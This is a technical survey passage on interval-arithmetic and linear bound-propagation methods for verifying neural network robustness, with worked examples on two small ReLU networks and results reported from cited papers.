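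When the derivatives vary little over the box, $[A']$ is close to the identity matrix, so the other variables hardly affect row $i$. In the linear example, $[A']$ is exactly the identity, and one step returns the point $(0,0)$. Without $P$, the same formula gives $x_1 \in -[-1,1]$ and removes nothing.

Krawczyk's variant avoids dividing by intervals. *Gaussian Belief Propagation and Periodic Jacobi Matrices on Trees* (2026) states it for an arbitrary matrix $Y$, usually an approximate inverse of the Jacobian:

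$$K(X) = x_0 - Y f(x_0) + (I - Y[A])(X - x_0).$$

If $K(X)$ lies strictly inside $X$, there is exactly one solution in $X$.

Preconditioning takes time proportional to $n^3$ and widens the enclosure. Araya and colleagues add that the matrix conditions it needs often hold only on small boxes, which appear late in a search.

Adding equations in this way also completes the proof for network A at every threshold $T > 2$ after HC4's first backward sweep, because the two pre-activations sum to $2x_1$. This avoids HC4's slow convergence near $T = 2$. On network B, the addition has no effect at $T = 2.5$ because HC4 forces no neuron to be active.

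### Why a robustness query has the wrong form

Interval Newton works best with as many equations as unknowns, because such systems usually have isolated solutions that the box can shrink towards. A robustness query on the whole network is one inequality in $n$ inputs. If some input gives an output above $T$, all nearby inputs do too, so the counterexamples fill a region with positive volume and the method has no single point to converge to.

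Writing one equation per neuron doesn't help. A network with $m$ neurons and $n$ inputs has $m$ equations in $m+n$ unknowns, so a network that reads a 784-pixel image is 784 equations short of a square system. Treating the inputs as fixed parameters makes the system square. But each neuron then depends only on earlier ones, so solving the system amounts to another forward pass and cannot shrink the input box.

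Interval Newton can also be used to look for the input that maximises the output. At a maximum inside the box, all $n$ partial derivatives of a smooth function are zero, which gives $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns. Newton's method uses the second derivatives to solve them. In a ReLU network these are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist, so the matrix that the solver has to invert is singular. With smooth activations the matrix may be invertible, but the maximum can also lie on the boundary of the box, which has $3^n - 1$ faces of all dimensions.

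### Fixed points and equilibrium networks

Recurrent networks lead to square systems. A fixed point is a state that the network maps to itself, so $n$ neurons give $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns. Kubica, Hoser and Wiliński (2020), in *Interval methods for seeking fixed points of recurrent neural networks*, searched for all fixed points of small Hopfield-like networks, in which every neuron connects to every other and the fixed points serve as stored patterns. With a sigmoid $\sigma$ that ranges from $-1$ to $1$, the equations are

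$$x_i - \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}x_j\Big) = 0, \qquad i = 1,\dots,n.$$

The solver applies Newton to one variable at a time on large boxes and switches to preconditioned Gauss–Seidel on smaller ones. For four neurons and one stored pattern, it found three fixed points in under a second and proved two of them. Networks with eight neurons took one or two seconds. With twelve neurons, the search took 12,107 seconds on 24 threads and required nearly 246 million bisections, so even a well-suited problem soon becomes too large.

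Kubica and colleagues also tried the reverse problem of finding weights that produce a given fixed point. For four neurons, this means solving four equations in twelve unknowns, and they stopped the solver after three hours without a result. When no suitable weights existed, however, the solver proved this within about two seconds. A robustness query also has fewer equations than unknowns, but a verifier only needs to prove that there are no solutions, as the solver did here.

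Deep equilibrium networks, a more recent use of fixed points, define their hidden state $x$ as a solution of $x = \varphi(Wx + Uu + c)$ for the input $u$, rather than passing data through a list of layers. A robustness query lets $u$ range over a box. *Continuation and bifurcations of periodic orbits and symbolic dynamics* (2024) contains a version of the interval Newton theorem for this case. The solver encloses the derivatives of the residual $x - \varphi(Wx + Uu + c)$ with respect to $x$ over the input box and a state box, and the residual itself at one state $x_0$ over the input box. If the resulting Newton interval lies strictly inside the state box, each input $u$ in its box has exactly one equilibrium in the state box.

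A single neuron with negative feedback, $x = u - \tfrac12\tanh(x)$ with $u \in [-0.1, 0.1]$, shows the gain in precision. The true equilibria lie within about $\pm 0.0667$. Repeatedly evaluating the right-hand side in intervals, starting from $[-0.5,0.5]$, settles at about $\pm 0.198$ because of the dependency problem. Interval Newton instead solves $x + \tfrac12\tanh(x) - u = 0$. The derivative lies in $[1.393, 1.5]$ and the residual at $x_0=0$ in $[-0.1,0.1]$, so the first step gives $\pm 0.072$ and the second $\pm 0.0668$. Box-consistency would do equally well with this one state variable, but with many states, preconditioning has the advantage of treating them together.

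*Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026) follows one equilibrium as the input moves along a path, and uses bounds on the inverse Jacobian to guarantee that the computation stays on the right solution. The method returns either a certified result or "inconclusive". The amount of computation is polynomial only if quantities such as the inverse Jacobian and the required precision are polynomially bounded. The preprint's experiments illustrate the training method but don't test every certificate. A path covers far fewer inputs than a box. At a fold, where two equilibria merge, the Jacobian is singular, so ordinary interval Newton cannot prove uniqueness. Borisevich handles simple folds by following the curve of solutions instead of the input.

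### Slopes of a ReLU network

For feed-forward networks, the most useful part of interval Newton is its enclosure of the derivatives. A ReLU has slope 0 on negative inputs, slope 1 on positive inputs and no derivative at 0. At such a kink, Clarke's generalised gradient replaces the derivative with the set of all limits of nearby derivatives and everything between them, which for the ReLU is the interval $[0,1]$. The mean value theorem still holds with a suitable element of this gradient in place of the derivative.

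A verifier can compute slope bounds with one forward and one backward pass. The forward pass is IBP, which determines the slope interval of each ReLU:

$$D_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } l_j \ge 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } u_j \le 0,\\ [0,1] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $[l_j,u_j]$ is the neuron's pre-activation interval. In the first two cases the ReLU is linear on the whole interval, even if an endpoint is 0. The backward pass multiplies the weights and slopes in interval arithmetic, $G = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1$, where each $D_\ell$ is now a diagonal matrix. The interval $G_i$ then bounds the network's slope in input $i$.

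In network A, the slopes $g_1$ and $g_2$ lie in $[0,1]$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $g_1+g_2 \in [0,2]$, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $g_1-g_2 \in [-1,1]$. In network B, both derivatives lie in $[-2,2]$.

Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks*, give a rigorous basis for using generalised gradients. Their derivative comes from domain theory, a branch of mathematics that describes computation by successive approximation, and it coincides with Clarke's gradient. They use it to derive an algorithm that bounds a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. They prove the algorithm sound, and also complete for differentiable networks and for ReLU networks in "general position". Their implementation uses arbitrary-precision intervals, so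 it also controls rounding error. They acknowledge that it doesn't scale to large networks. Computing a ReLU network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and even approximating it is hard. Zhou and colleagues see such methods mainly as a source of reliable values for checking faster methods.

### Mean-value form and monotonicity

The mean-value form bounds a function by its value at one point plus the largest change that the slopes allow:

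$$f(X) \subseteq f(m) + \sum_i G_i\,(X_i - m_i).$$

If the centre $m$ is an image and each pixel changes by at most $\epsilon$, the network's output changes by at most $\epsilon \sum_i \max|G_i|$. Robustness proofs based on a local Lipschitz constant use the same inequality.

At the centre of the square, network A outputs 0. Its output is therefore at most $0 + 2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1 = 3$, compared with IBP's bound of 4. Network B also outputs 0 there, so its bound is $2+2 = 4$, half of IBP's 8. Neither bound proves $y < 2.5$.

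These intervals are no narrower than IBP's. For network A, the mean-value form gives $[-3,3]$, with width 6, while IBP gives $[0,4]$, with width 4. For network B, both intervals have width 8. The mean-value form improves the upper bound because it starts from an exact value near the bottom of the true range, but its lower bound is much worse. A solver can intersect the two results to get $[0,3]$ for network A and $[0,4]$ for network B.

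Araya and colleagues give an example in which the mean-value form gives looser bounds than natural interval evaluation at both ends, because the slopes vary too much over a large box. The true range of $3x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_1x_2$ on $[-1,3]\times[-1,5]$ is $[0,67]$. Natural evaluation gives $[-5,67]$, and the mean-value form gives $[-76,94]$.

The verifier can also use the slope bounds to test for monotonicity. If $G_i$ contains no negative values, the output never decreases as $x_i$ increases, so its maximum over the box occurs with $x_i$ at its upper end. The verifier can then replace the interval for $x_i$ with that number when computing the upper bound, which eliminates the dependency problem for $x_i$ in that bound. If every input passes a test of this kind, the maximum is at a known corner, and running the network once there settles the query as "sat" or "unsat".

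Network A's slope with respect to $x_1$ lies in $[0,2]$, so its output never decreases in $x_1$ and the verifier can set $x_1 = 1$ to find the maximum. The pre-activations become $1+x_2$ and $1-x_2$, both in $[0,2]$. Both neurons are therefore active, their slopes with respect to $x_2$ cancel, and the mean-value form gives exactly $y = 2$. This proves $y<T$ for every $T > 2$ without any rounds or slices. IBP would still give an upper bound of 4 at $x_1=1$, so the proof needs both the monotonicity test and the slopes.

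Slopes also improve box-consistency on network A through the narrowing formula given earlier. At $x_1 = -1$, IBP bounds the output by 0, and the slope is at most 2. Any counterexample for $T = 2.5$ must therefore have $x_1 \ge -1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25$, the same cut that the halving procedure approaches by repeated tests. For $x_2$, each step removes $T-2$ from the interval. At $T=2.01$ this takes about 200 steps, compared with 766 evaluations for halving, but the number of steps still grows like $1/(T-2)$.

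On network B, the slope intervals contain both positive and negative values, so the monotonicity test fails. It still fails when the box is restricted to $x_1 \ge 0$, even though $y = 2\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)$ never decreases in $x_1$ there. All four neurons are still unstable, and the computed slope is still $[-2,2]$. The layer-by-layer calculation allows $|x_1+x_2|$ and $|x_1-x_2|$ to have slope $-1$ in $x_1$ at the same input, which would require $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ to both be negative, and hence $x_1 < 0$.

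The slope bounds thus have their own dependency problem. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, found the same loss when bounding the derivative expressions that show whether a controlled system's trajectories converge. The proof needs an upper bound of at most zero. In their example, two algebraically equal formulas give $[-5.75, 1.5]$ and $[-5, 0]$, so only the second proves the property. The second formula combines the other terms before multiplying by the repeated factor.

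When the ReLUs' states are known, the slopes are ordinary numbers and cancel exactly. In the earlier example of ten alternating rotations, the backward pass multiplies the matrices together, so the mean-value form gives the exact range. When some neurons are unstable, the pass multiplies interval matrices, and the overestimation again grows from layer to layer.

### Why a kink slows convergence

For smooth functions on a box of width $w$, the mean-value form overestimates the width of the output range by an amount proportional to $w^2$, whereas IBP's excess usually shrinks only in proportion to $w$. The mean-value form gains the extra factor of $w$ because each slope varies by an amount proportional to $w$, and the formula multiplies this variation by a distance that is also proportional to $w$. For $x^2$ on $[c-r,c+r]$ with $c > r > 0$, the mean-value form's excess is $4r^2$, so halving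 the radius divides it by four.

The slope interval of a ReLU on $[-r,r]$ is $[0,1]$ for every positive $r$, so it doesn't shrink as the interval around the kink does. The mean-value form gives $[-r,r]$, while the true range is $[0,r]$, so half the computed width is excess however small $r$ is. Interval Newton loses its quadratic convergence for the same reason. For $f(x) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the slope lies in $[1,2]$ on any interval around the root at 0, and the formula only guarantees that each step halves the width, which bisection also does.

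The form is exact on boxes that no kink crosses. On $[0.5,1]\times[-0.25,0.25]$, both neurons of network A are active and its slopes are 2 and 0. The value at the centre is 1.5, so the form gives $1.5 \pm 2\cdot 0.25 = [1,2]$, which is the true range. IBP gives $[0.5,2.5]$. Splitting a large box produces more and more boxes without kinks, but on the boxes that a kink crosses, the form still overestimates the range by an amount proportional to the box's width. In a wide network, a box large enough to be of interest usually contains many kinks.

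### X-Newton and inequalities

X-Newton, which Araya and colleagues introduced in 2012, adapts interval Newton to inequalities and to systems with fewer equations than unknowns. It starts from a corner of the box instead of the midpoint. Every other point then lies in a known direction from the starting point, so the solver knows which end of each slope interval gives the bound. From the lower corner $l$, the upper bound is

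$$f(x) \le f(l) + \sum_i \overline{G}_i\,(x_i - l_i),$$

where $\overline{G}_i$ is the upper end of $G_i$. This is an ordinary linear inequality, and the inequalities for all constraints together describe a polytope that contains every solution. For each variable, two linear programs find its minimum and maximum over that polytope. The solver repeats the process on the smaller box and needs no preconditioning.

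For network A, the corner $(-1,-1)$ gives $y \le 3 + 2x_1 + x_2$ and the opposite corner gives $y \le 3 - x_2$. With $y \ge 2.5$, the second inequality implies $x_2 \le 0.5$, and the first then implies $x_1 \ge -0.5$. Further rounds, again from the lower and upper corners, empty the box:

| Round | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $[-0.5,1]$ | $[-1,0.5]$ |
| 2 | $[0,1]$ | $[-1,0]$ |
| 3 | $[0.75,1]$ | $[-1,-0.5]$ |
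| 4 | empty | empty |

Close to $T=2$, the early rounds move each end by only $T-2$, so the number of rounds grows like $1/(T-2)$, as it does for HC4. On network B, the two corners give $y \le 6 + 2(x_1+x_2)$ and $y \le 6 - 2(x_1+x_2)$. At $T = 2.5$, these bounds cut off two corners of the square, but each input can still take every value in its interval, so the box doesn't shrink.

| Method | Network A: proves $y<T$ for $T$ above | Network B: proves $y<T$ for $T$ above |
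|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 | 8 |
| Mean-value form at the centre | 3 | 4 |
| Monotonicity test, then mean-value form | 2 | 4 |
| X-Newton with two opposite corners | 2 | 6 |
| True maximum of $y$ | 2 | 2 |

Choosing the corner that gives the tightest relaxation is NP-hard. Araya and colleagues tried an exponential search, but the best corner was hardly better than a random one, so they use a random corner and its opposite. X-Newton solved all 24 of their test systems of smooth equations within 1,000 seconds, while their best earlier contractor solved 18. One system with ten variables took 0.17 seconds instead of more than an hour. X-Newton was slower on ten of the systems, by at most 39%. The comparison somewhat favours X-Newton, because Araya and colleagues left out any system that none of the tested methods could solve in 1,000 seconds. The largest system had 60 variables and none was a neural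 network, so the results don't show how the method would perform on an image classifier.

X-Newton derives its linear inequalities from slopes of the whole function, whereas the verifiers in the next section relax each neuron separately.

### Second derivatives and polynomial networks

*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) uses second derivatives. Polynomial networks have no activation functions. They multiply intermediate results by weighted sums of the inputs, so the output is a polynomial, which is smooth everywhere. This polynomial is hard to bound tightly with interval arithmetic because every multiplication reuses the same inputs.

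Let $g$ be the correct class's score minus another class's score, which must be positive on the whole input box. The verifier's method, α-convexification, replaces $g$ with

$$g_\alpha(x) = g(x) + \alpha\sum_i (x_i - l_i)(x_i - u_i).$$

Each product is zero or negative inside the box, so $g_\alpha$ never exceeds $g$. If $\alpha$ is large enough, $g_\alpha$ is also convex, and gradient descent can find its minimum, which is a lower bound on $g$. It is enough for $\alpha$ to be at least half the size of the most negative eigenvalue that $g$'s Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) can have on the box. The gap between $g$ and $g_\alpha$ is at most $\tfrac{\alpha}{4}\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the width of input $i$'s interval, so it shrinks with the square of the box's width.

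The verifier uses IBP to bound the Hessian's entries, so the dependency problem makes $\alpha$ larger than necessary. This excess matters less than in a direct IBP bound because the formula multiplies it by squared widths. For 784 pixels and changes of up to 0.015, the gap is at most about $0.18\alpha$. But for high-degree networks and large perturbations, direct IBP can give tighter bounds.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared their method with IBP and with DeepT-Fast, which uses zonotopes, a kind of tilted box that keeps some of the dependence between neurons. The table gives the percentage of images each method proved robust. The last column gives the percentage for which an attack found no counterexample, which is an upper limit on the percentage that can be proved robust.

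| Data and network degree | Perturbation | IBP | DeepT-Fast | α-convexification | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, degree 4 | 0.015 | 0 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| MNIST, degree 4 | 0.026 | 0 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2 | 1/255 | 0 | 23.3 | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2 | 2/255 | 0 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4 | 1/255 | 0 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4 | 2/255 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
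| STL10, degree 4 | 1/255 | 0 | 14.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

The method comes close to the upper limit in most rows, but it takes much longer. On MNIST at 0.015, the reported times were 50 seconds for α-convexification, 2.3 for DeepT-Fast and 0.3 for IBP. On STL10, which has larger images, they were 2,481, 26 and 3.4 seconds.

The comparison probably understates how well IBP can perform. The IBP runs ended within a few seconds despite a 120-second limit, which suggests they split the input box very little. The paper's formula for IBP also bounds the two classes' scores separately, which gives looser bounds than merging the subtraction into the last layer. Still, DeepT-Fast proved many images robust in similarly short runs, so plain intervals clearly work poorly on these networks.

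The researchers expect the method to extend to other twice-differentiable networks, but they could not yet verify the deep, high-degree polynomial networks that perform best. The method does not transfer to ReLU networks because their Hessian is zero between the kinks and undefined at them.

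## How much precision do linear bound-propagation methods recover?

Most current verifiers for ReLU networks use linear bound propagation. They bound each neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier neurons, then combine these functions into one linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs. Networks A and B both have a true maximum output of 2. Linear bound propagation gives an upper bound of 3 on network A, compared with IBP's 4, and an upper bound of 4 on network B, compared with IBP's 8.

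Two groups published the method within a few months of each other. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) calls it CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) calls it DeepPoly. On ReLU networks, the two analyses differ only in how they break ties.

### Two lines for each neuron

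Suppose a ReLU's pre-activation $z$ lies in $[l,u]$. Only an unstable neuron, with $l < 0 < u$, needs an approximation:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 is sound. Using both lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation, the tightest convex region that contains the graph on $[l,u]$.

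DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower lines, because keeping both would multiply the number of constraints from layer to layer. It picks the line with the smaller area between it and the upper line. That area is $\tfrac12 u(u-l)$ for slope 0 and $\tfrac12|l|(u-l)$ for slope 1, so slope 1 gives the smaller area when $u > |l|$. When $u = |l|$ the areas are equal, and DeepPoly uses slope 0 while CROWN uses slope 1.

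CROWN also covers smooth activations. Where a sigmoid curves downwards, for example, a tangent bounds it from above and the chord between its endpoints on the input interval bounds it from below. As with the mean-value form, the excess shrinks faster on smooth curves than at a ReLU's kink as the interval narrows.

### Substituting back to the input

To find an upper bound on a neuron or an output, the verifier works backwards:

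1. Write the quantity as a weighted sum of the previous layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
3. Replace each pre-activation by its own weighted sum, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Insert the input box, using the upper end of each input with a positive coefficient and the lower end of each input with a negative one.

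A lower bound swaps the roles of the two lines. The last step is exact, because each input now occurs once.

In network A, both pre-activations lie in $[-2,2]$, so each ReLU is at most $(z+2)/2$. Therefore

$$y \;\le\; \frac{z_1+2}{2} + \frac{z_2+2}{2} \;=\; \frac{(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)}{2} + 2 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3 .$$

The two occurrences of $x_2$ cancel, which cannot happen in IBP because it inserts the box before the addition.

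In network B, the neurons come in pairs with opposite pre-activations:

$$y \;\le\; \frac{z_1+2}{2} + \frac{-z_1+2}{2} + \frac{z_2+2}{2} + \frac{-z_2+2}{2} \;=\; 4 .$$

All the inputs cancel here, and the bound is 4 at every point of the square. Neither bound proves $y < 2.5$.

The common label "layerwise" can mislead because it describes only how these methods relax each neuron. The verifier picks a neuron's two lines from that neuron's interval alone, but the final bound is a single linear function of the inputs. That function adds up the contributions of all paths through the network before the verifier substitutes the input intervals, so contributions can cancel across the whole network. Anyone comparing "layer-by-layer bounds" with "the whole network as one constraint" therefore has to specify which category includes linear bound propagation.

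A second hidden layer makes the benefit of waiting until the input clearer. Singh and colleagues use a worked example that begins with network A's two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and continues with

$$z_3 = h_1 + h_2, \qquad z_4 = h_1 - h_2, \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_4) + 1 .$$

The true maximum of $v$ is 5, and IBP gives 7. Linear bounds give $z_3 \le 3$ and $z_4 \le 2$, and a verifier that inserted these two numbers straight away would get $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$. DeepPoly instead substitutes through both layers. Since $z_3$ is never negative and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_4) \le (z_4+2)/2$,

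$$v \;\le\; z_3 + \tfrac12 z_4 + 2 \;=\; \tfrac32 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2 + 2 \;\le\; x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + 4 \;\le\; 5.5 .$$

### Symbolic intervals and zonotopes

Symbolic intervals apply the same idea in the forward direction. Each neuron has one lower and one upper linear function of the inputs, computed from the functions of the previous layer. This method needs only a single pass, and it produced the cancellation in Kern and colleagues' example.

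The drawback is that the forward pass can use a neuron's upper bound in one place and its lower bound in another. In the deeper example, $z_3$ uses the upper line of $h_2$ and $z_4$ uses its lower line, so the forward pass gives $v \le 6$. DeepPoly first adds up the coefficients of $h_2$, which total $+\tfrac12$, and therefore uses only the upper line. This requires a separate backward pass for every layer whose intervals it needs, and Kern and colleagues point out that the work grows with the square of the number of layers. They prefer a compromise that turns selected neurons into new variables during a forward pass, so that later layers can still cancel them.

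A zonotope also moves forwards, but it keeps the dependence between neurons. It describes each neuron as a linear function of the inputs plus error terms, one for each unstable neuron, and neurons that share an error term can cancel it. For network A,

$$h_1 = \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_1, \qquad e_1 \in [-1,1].$$

This form forces the lower and upper lines to be parallel, which often makes the lower line worse. The output range for network A becomes $[-1,3]$, although no sum of ReLUs can be negative.

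| Method | Network A | Network B | Upper bound on $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | $[0,4]$ | $[0,8]$ | 7 |
| Symbolic intervals, lower slope 0 | $[0,3]$ | $[0,4]$ | 6 |
| Zonotope | $[-1,3]$ | $[0,4]$ | 5.5 |
| DeepPoly | $[0,3]$ | $[0,4]$ | 5.5 |
| CROWN (slope 1 in a tie) | $[-2,3]$ | $[0,4]$ | 6 |
| True range or maximum | $[0,2]$ | $[0,2]$ | 5 |

Linear bounds can evidently be worse than IBP at one end of the range, so it makes sense to compute both and intersect them.

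Zhang and colleagues measured how much precision is gained by allowing non-parallel lines. They compared CROWN, which allows them, with Fast-Lin, which uses parallel lines, by searching for the largest change per pixel that each could prove harmless. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average was 0.00997 for CROWN and 0.00823 for Fast-Lin. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network of the same width, it was 0.00169 for CROWN and 0.00134 for Fast-Lin. CROWN took about twice as long as Fast-Lin, at 3.57 seconds per image on the MNIST network and 16.66 on the CIFAR-10 network.

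The same experiment included Fast-Lip, which bounds the network's local Lipschitz constant and so resembles the mean-value form. On networks A and B, the mean-value form at the centre gives upper bounds of 3 and 4, the same as DeepPoly. But on the larger networks, Fast-Lip proved robustness only to changes of up to 0.00264 on MNIST and 0.00008 on CIFAR-10, about a quarter and a twentieth of CROWN's figures. Bounding an unstable ReLU's slope by $[0,1]$ is much less precise than bounding its output between two lines, and the loss of precision builds up with depth.

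### Tuning the slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly choose each neuron's lower slope by a fixed rule based on that neuron alone, regardless of how the rest of the network uses its output. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes that, as a result, extra running time cannot improve their bounds. α-CROWN can use extra time to tighten the bounds because it treats each lower slope $\alpha$ as a parameter and adjusts it by gradient descent. Any value between 0 and 1 is sound, so the search can stop at any step and still return a valid bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used gradient-based tightening of this kind to speed up branch-and-bound.

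The neuron $z_4 = h_1 - h_2$ shows what there is to gain. Its upper bound uses the upper line of $h_1$ and the lower line of $h_2$:

$$z_4 \;\le\; \frac{z_1+2}{2} - \alpha z_2 \;=\; \big(\tfrac12-\alpha\big)x_1 + \big(\tfrac12+\alpha\big)x_2 + 1 .$$

On the square, the right-hand side is at most 2 when $\alpha \le \tfrac12$ and at most $1 + 2\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is larger. CROWN's slope of 1 gives 3, and gradient descent from there lowers the bound to 2, which is the true maximum. For the outputs of networks A and B, however, tuning does not change the upper bound. All the output weights are positive, so the calculation uses only the upper lines, which have no free parameter.

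### Why the intermediate intervals still matter

The verifier needs $l$ and $u$ for each neuron before it can draw the lines. These intervals are the only place where linear bound propagation still discards the relations between neurons, and a loose interval loosens the bounds that depend on it. If the interval for $z_4$ in the deeper example is $[-3,3]$ instead of $[-2,2]$, the upper line on its ReLU rises from $(z_4+2)/2$ to $(z_4+3)/2$, and the bound on $v$ rises from 5.5 to 6. In a deep network, the looser result would feed into the next layer's intervals, and through them into those of later layers. A wider interval can also make the verifier treat a stable neuron as unstable, which adds an approximation that a tighter interval would have avoided.

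Verifiers therefore run the whole backward procedure for the hidden neurons as well as the output, and this accounts for most of the computation. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, Zhang and colleagues estimate CROWN's running time to be on the order of $m^2n^3$, whereas IBP needs on the order of $mn^2$ operations. The ratio is $mn$, or roughly 4,000 for four layers of 1,024 neurons. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, takes the hidden neurons' intervals from IBP and runs the backward pass only for the output, which loses some precision.

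*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents Luna, a C++ implementation of α-CROWN that tunes the slopes used for the intermediate intervals along with those of the final pass. Luna starts with IBP to find the stable neurons, keeps the IBP intervals for those, and runs backward passes for the rest. It minimises a quantity based only on the output bounds, so the optimiser may loosen an intermediate interval whenever that improves the output at the current step. LeCates and Wu found that this can backfire, because looser intervals make more neurons unstable. Luna therefore stores the tightest interval found so far for each neuron and never uses a wider one. It also tunes the lower and upper output bounds separately, since the slopes that suit one often don't suit the other.

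### The single-neuron barrier

Tuning the slopes cannot bring a verifier's upper bound on network A below 3. At the input $(1,0)$, both pre-activations equal 1 and both ReLUs output 1. Any convex region that contains the ReLU's graph on $[-2,2]$ also contains the segment from $(-2,0)$ to $(2,2)$, which has height 1.5 at $z = 1$. A method that encloses each neuron separately in such a region must therefore allow both neurons to equal 1.5 at once, which makes $y = 3$. In network B, such a method must allow each of the four neurons to equal 1 at the input $(0,0)$, so its bound cannot be below 4. DeepPoly reaches both limits in one pass.

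Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a family of verifiers, including IBP, zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly, shares this limit. The family also includes methods that solve the corresponding dual problem, because their best possible bound is the same. For a ReLU network, the limit is the optimum of a linear program that relaxes every unstable neuron to a triangle, provided that the intermediate intervals also come from such programs.

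They then measured how far this limit is from the exact answer. Solving one linear program per neuron bound is slow, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The table shows results, as percentages of test images, for MNIST networks with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The "exact solver" column gives the share of images that are truly not robust, or a range if the mixed-integer solver ran out of time on some images. The last two columns give the share that each relaxation failed to prove robust. "One pass" refers to Wong and Kolter's closed-form method, a close relative of CROWN.

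| Training | Perturbation | Exact solver | Best triangle relaxation | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| With the relaxation in the loss | 0.1 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| With the relaxation in the loss | 0.3 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

For the adversarially trained network at 0.1, the best triangle relaxation proves robustness for about 10 percentage points more images than a single pass does, but it still misses at least another 27 percentage points of images that are robust. Better slopes could therefore close at most about a quarter of the gap between a single pass and the true robust fraction. When training included the relaxation, little or no gap remained.

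Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest perturbation that could be proved safe around ten images from each of two data sets. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest perturbation at which an attack found a counterexample was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest that the best triangle relaxation could prove safe. On CIFAR-10, the factor was 1.5 to 2. These factors slightly overstate the relaxation's looseness, since an attack can miss the nearest counterexample.

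Later verifiers get past the convex relaxation barrier in several ways. kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA relax several neurons together, and *Beta-CROWN* counts them among the strongest incomplete methods of the time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes each neuron separately, but over all its inputs instead of only their weighted sum. Its fast version beat the best possible triangle relaxation in experiments. The winning tools in recent contests mostly rely on splitting the query into cases, which removes unstable neurons instead of relaxing them more tightly.

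The barrier concerns bounds on the output over a fixed box, so a verifier can also get past it by shrinking the box, as the interval solvers do. In network A, a counterexample to $y < 2.5$ must satisfy $x_1 + 2 \ge 2.5$, hence $x_1 \ge 0.5$. On that smaller box the pre-activations lie in $[-0.5, 2]$, the upper lines become $0.8(z + 0.5)$, and

$$y \;\le\; 1.6\,x_1 + 0.8 \;\le\; 2.4,$$

which proves the property in two rounds. With the threshold at 2.01, the same procedure takes 8 rounds, compared with 101 for HC4, because each round at least halves the remaining interval for $x_1$. The trick fails on network B, whose linear bound is the constant 4 and so says nothing about where a counterexample could be.

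### Precision and cost in 2026

On trained networks, linear bounds recover far more of IBP's loss than they do on networks A and B. In Szász and Bánhelyi's tests, linear bounds made the average output width of one network about 900 times smaller. Le and colleagues compared IBP, DeepPoly and α-CROWN on a decoder that reconstructs images from radio signals. The decoder has 143,400 parameters and takes 256 complex symbols (512 real numbers) as input. They tested 700 instances, covering every combination of ten images, five noise levels, seven limits on the reconstruction error and two descriptions of the input region.

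IBP proved none of the properties, while DeepPoly and α-CROWN proved the same 211, in about 0.10 and 0.11 seconds each. α-CROWN's first pass is equivalent to DeepPoly, and that pass was enough for every proof, so the tuning that follows it added none. This is limited evidence against tuning, because the seven limits share the same 100 bounds and tuning only helps when a bound just misses its limit. Both linear methods also needed a network that Le's group had trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, and they proved nothing without that training.

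The description of the input region mattered far more than the choice between DeepPoly and α-CROWN. An error in the receiver's phase estimate rotates all 256 symbols by the same unknown angle. Giving each symbol its own interval treats the rotations as independent, so the dependency problem arises before the first layer. Le and colleagues instead encoded the rotation as an extra linear layer whose inputs are the shared rotation's two coordinates. Linear bounds can then carry the shared rotation through the decoder, and the number of proofs rose from 19 to 192.

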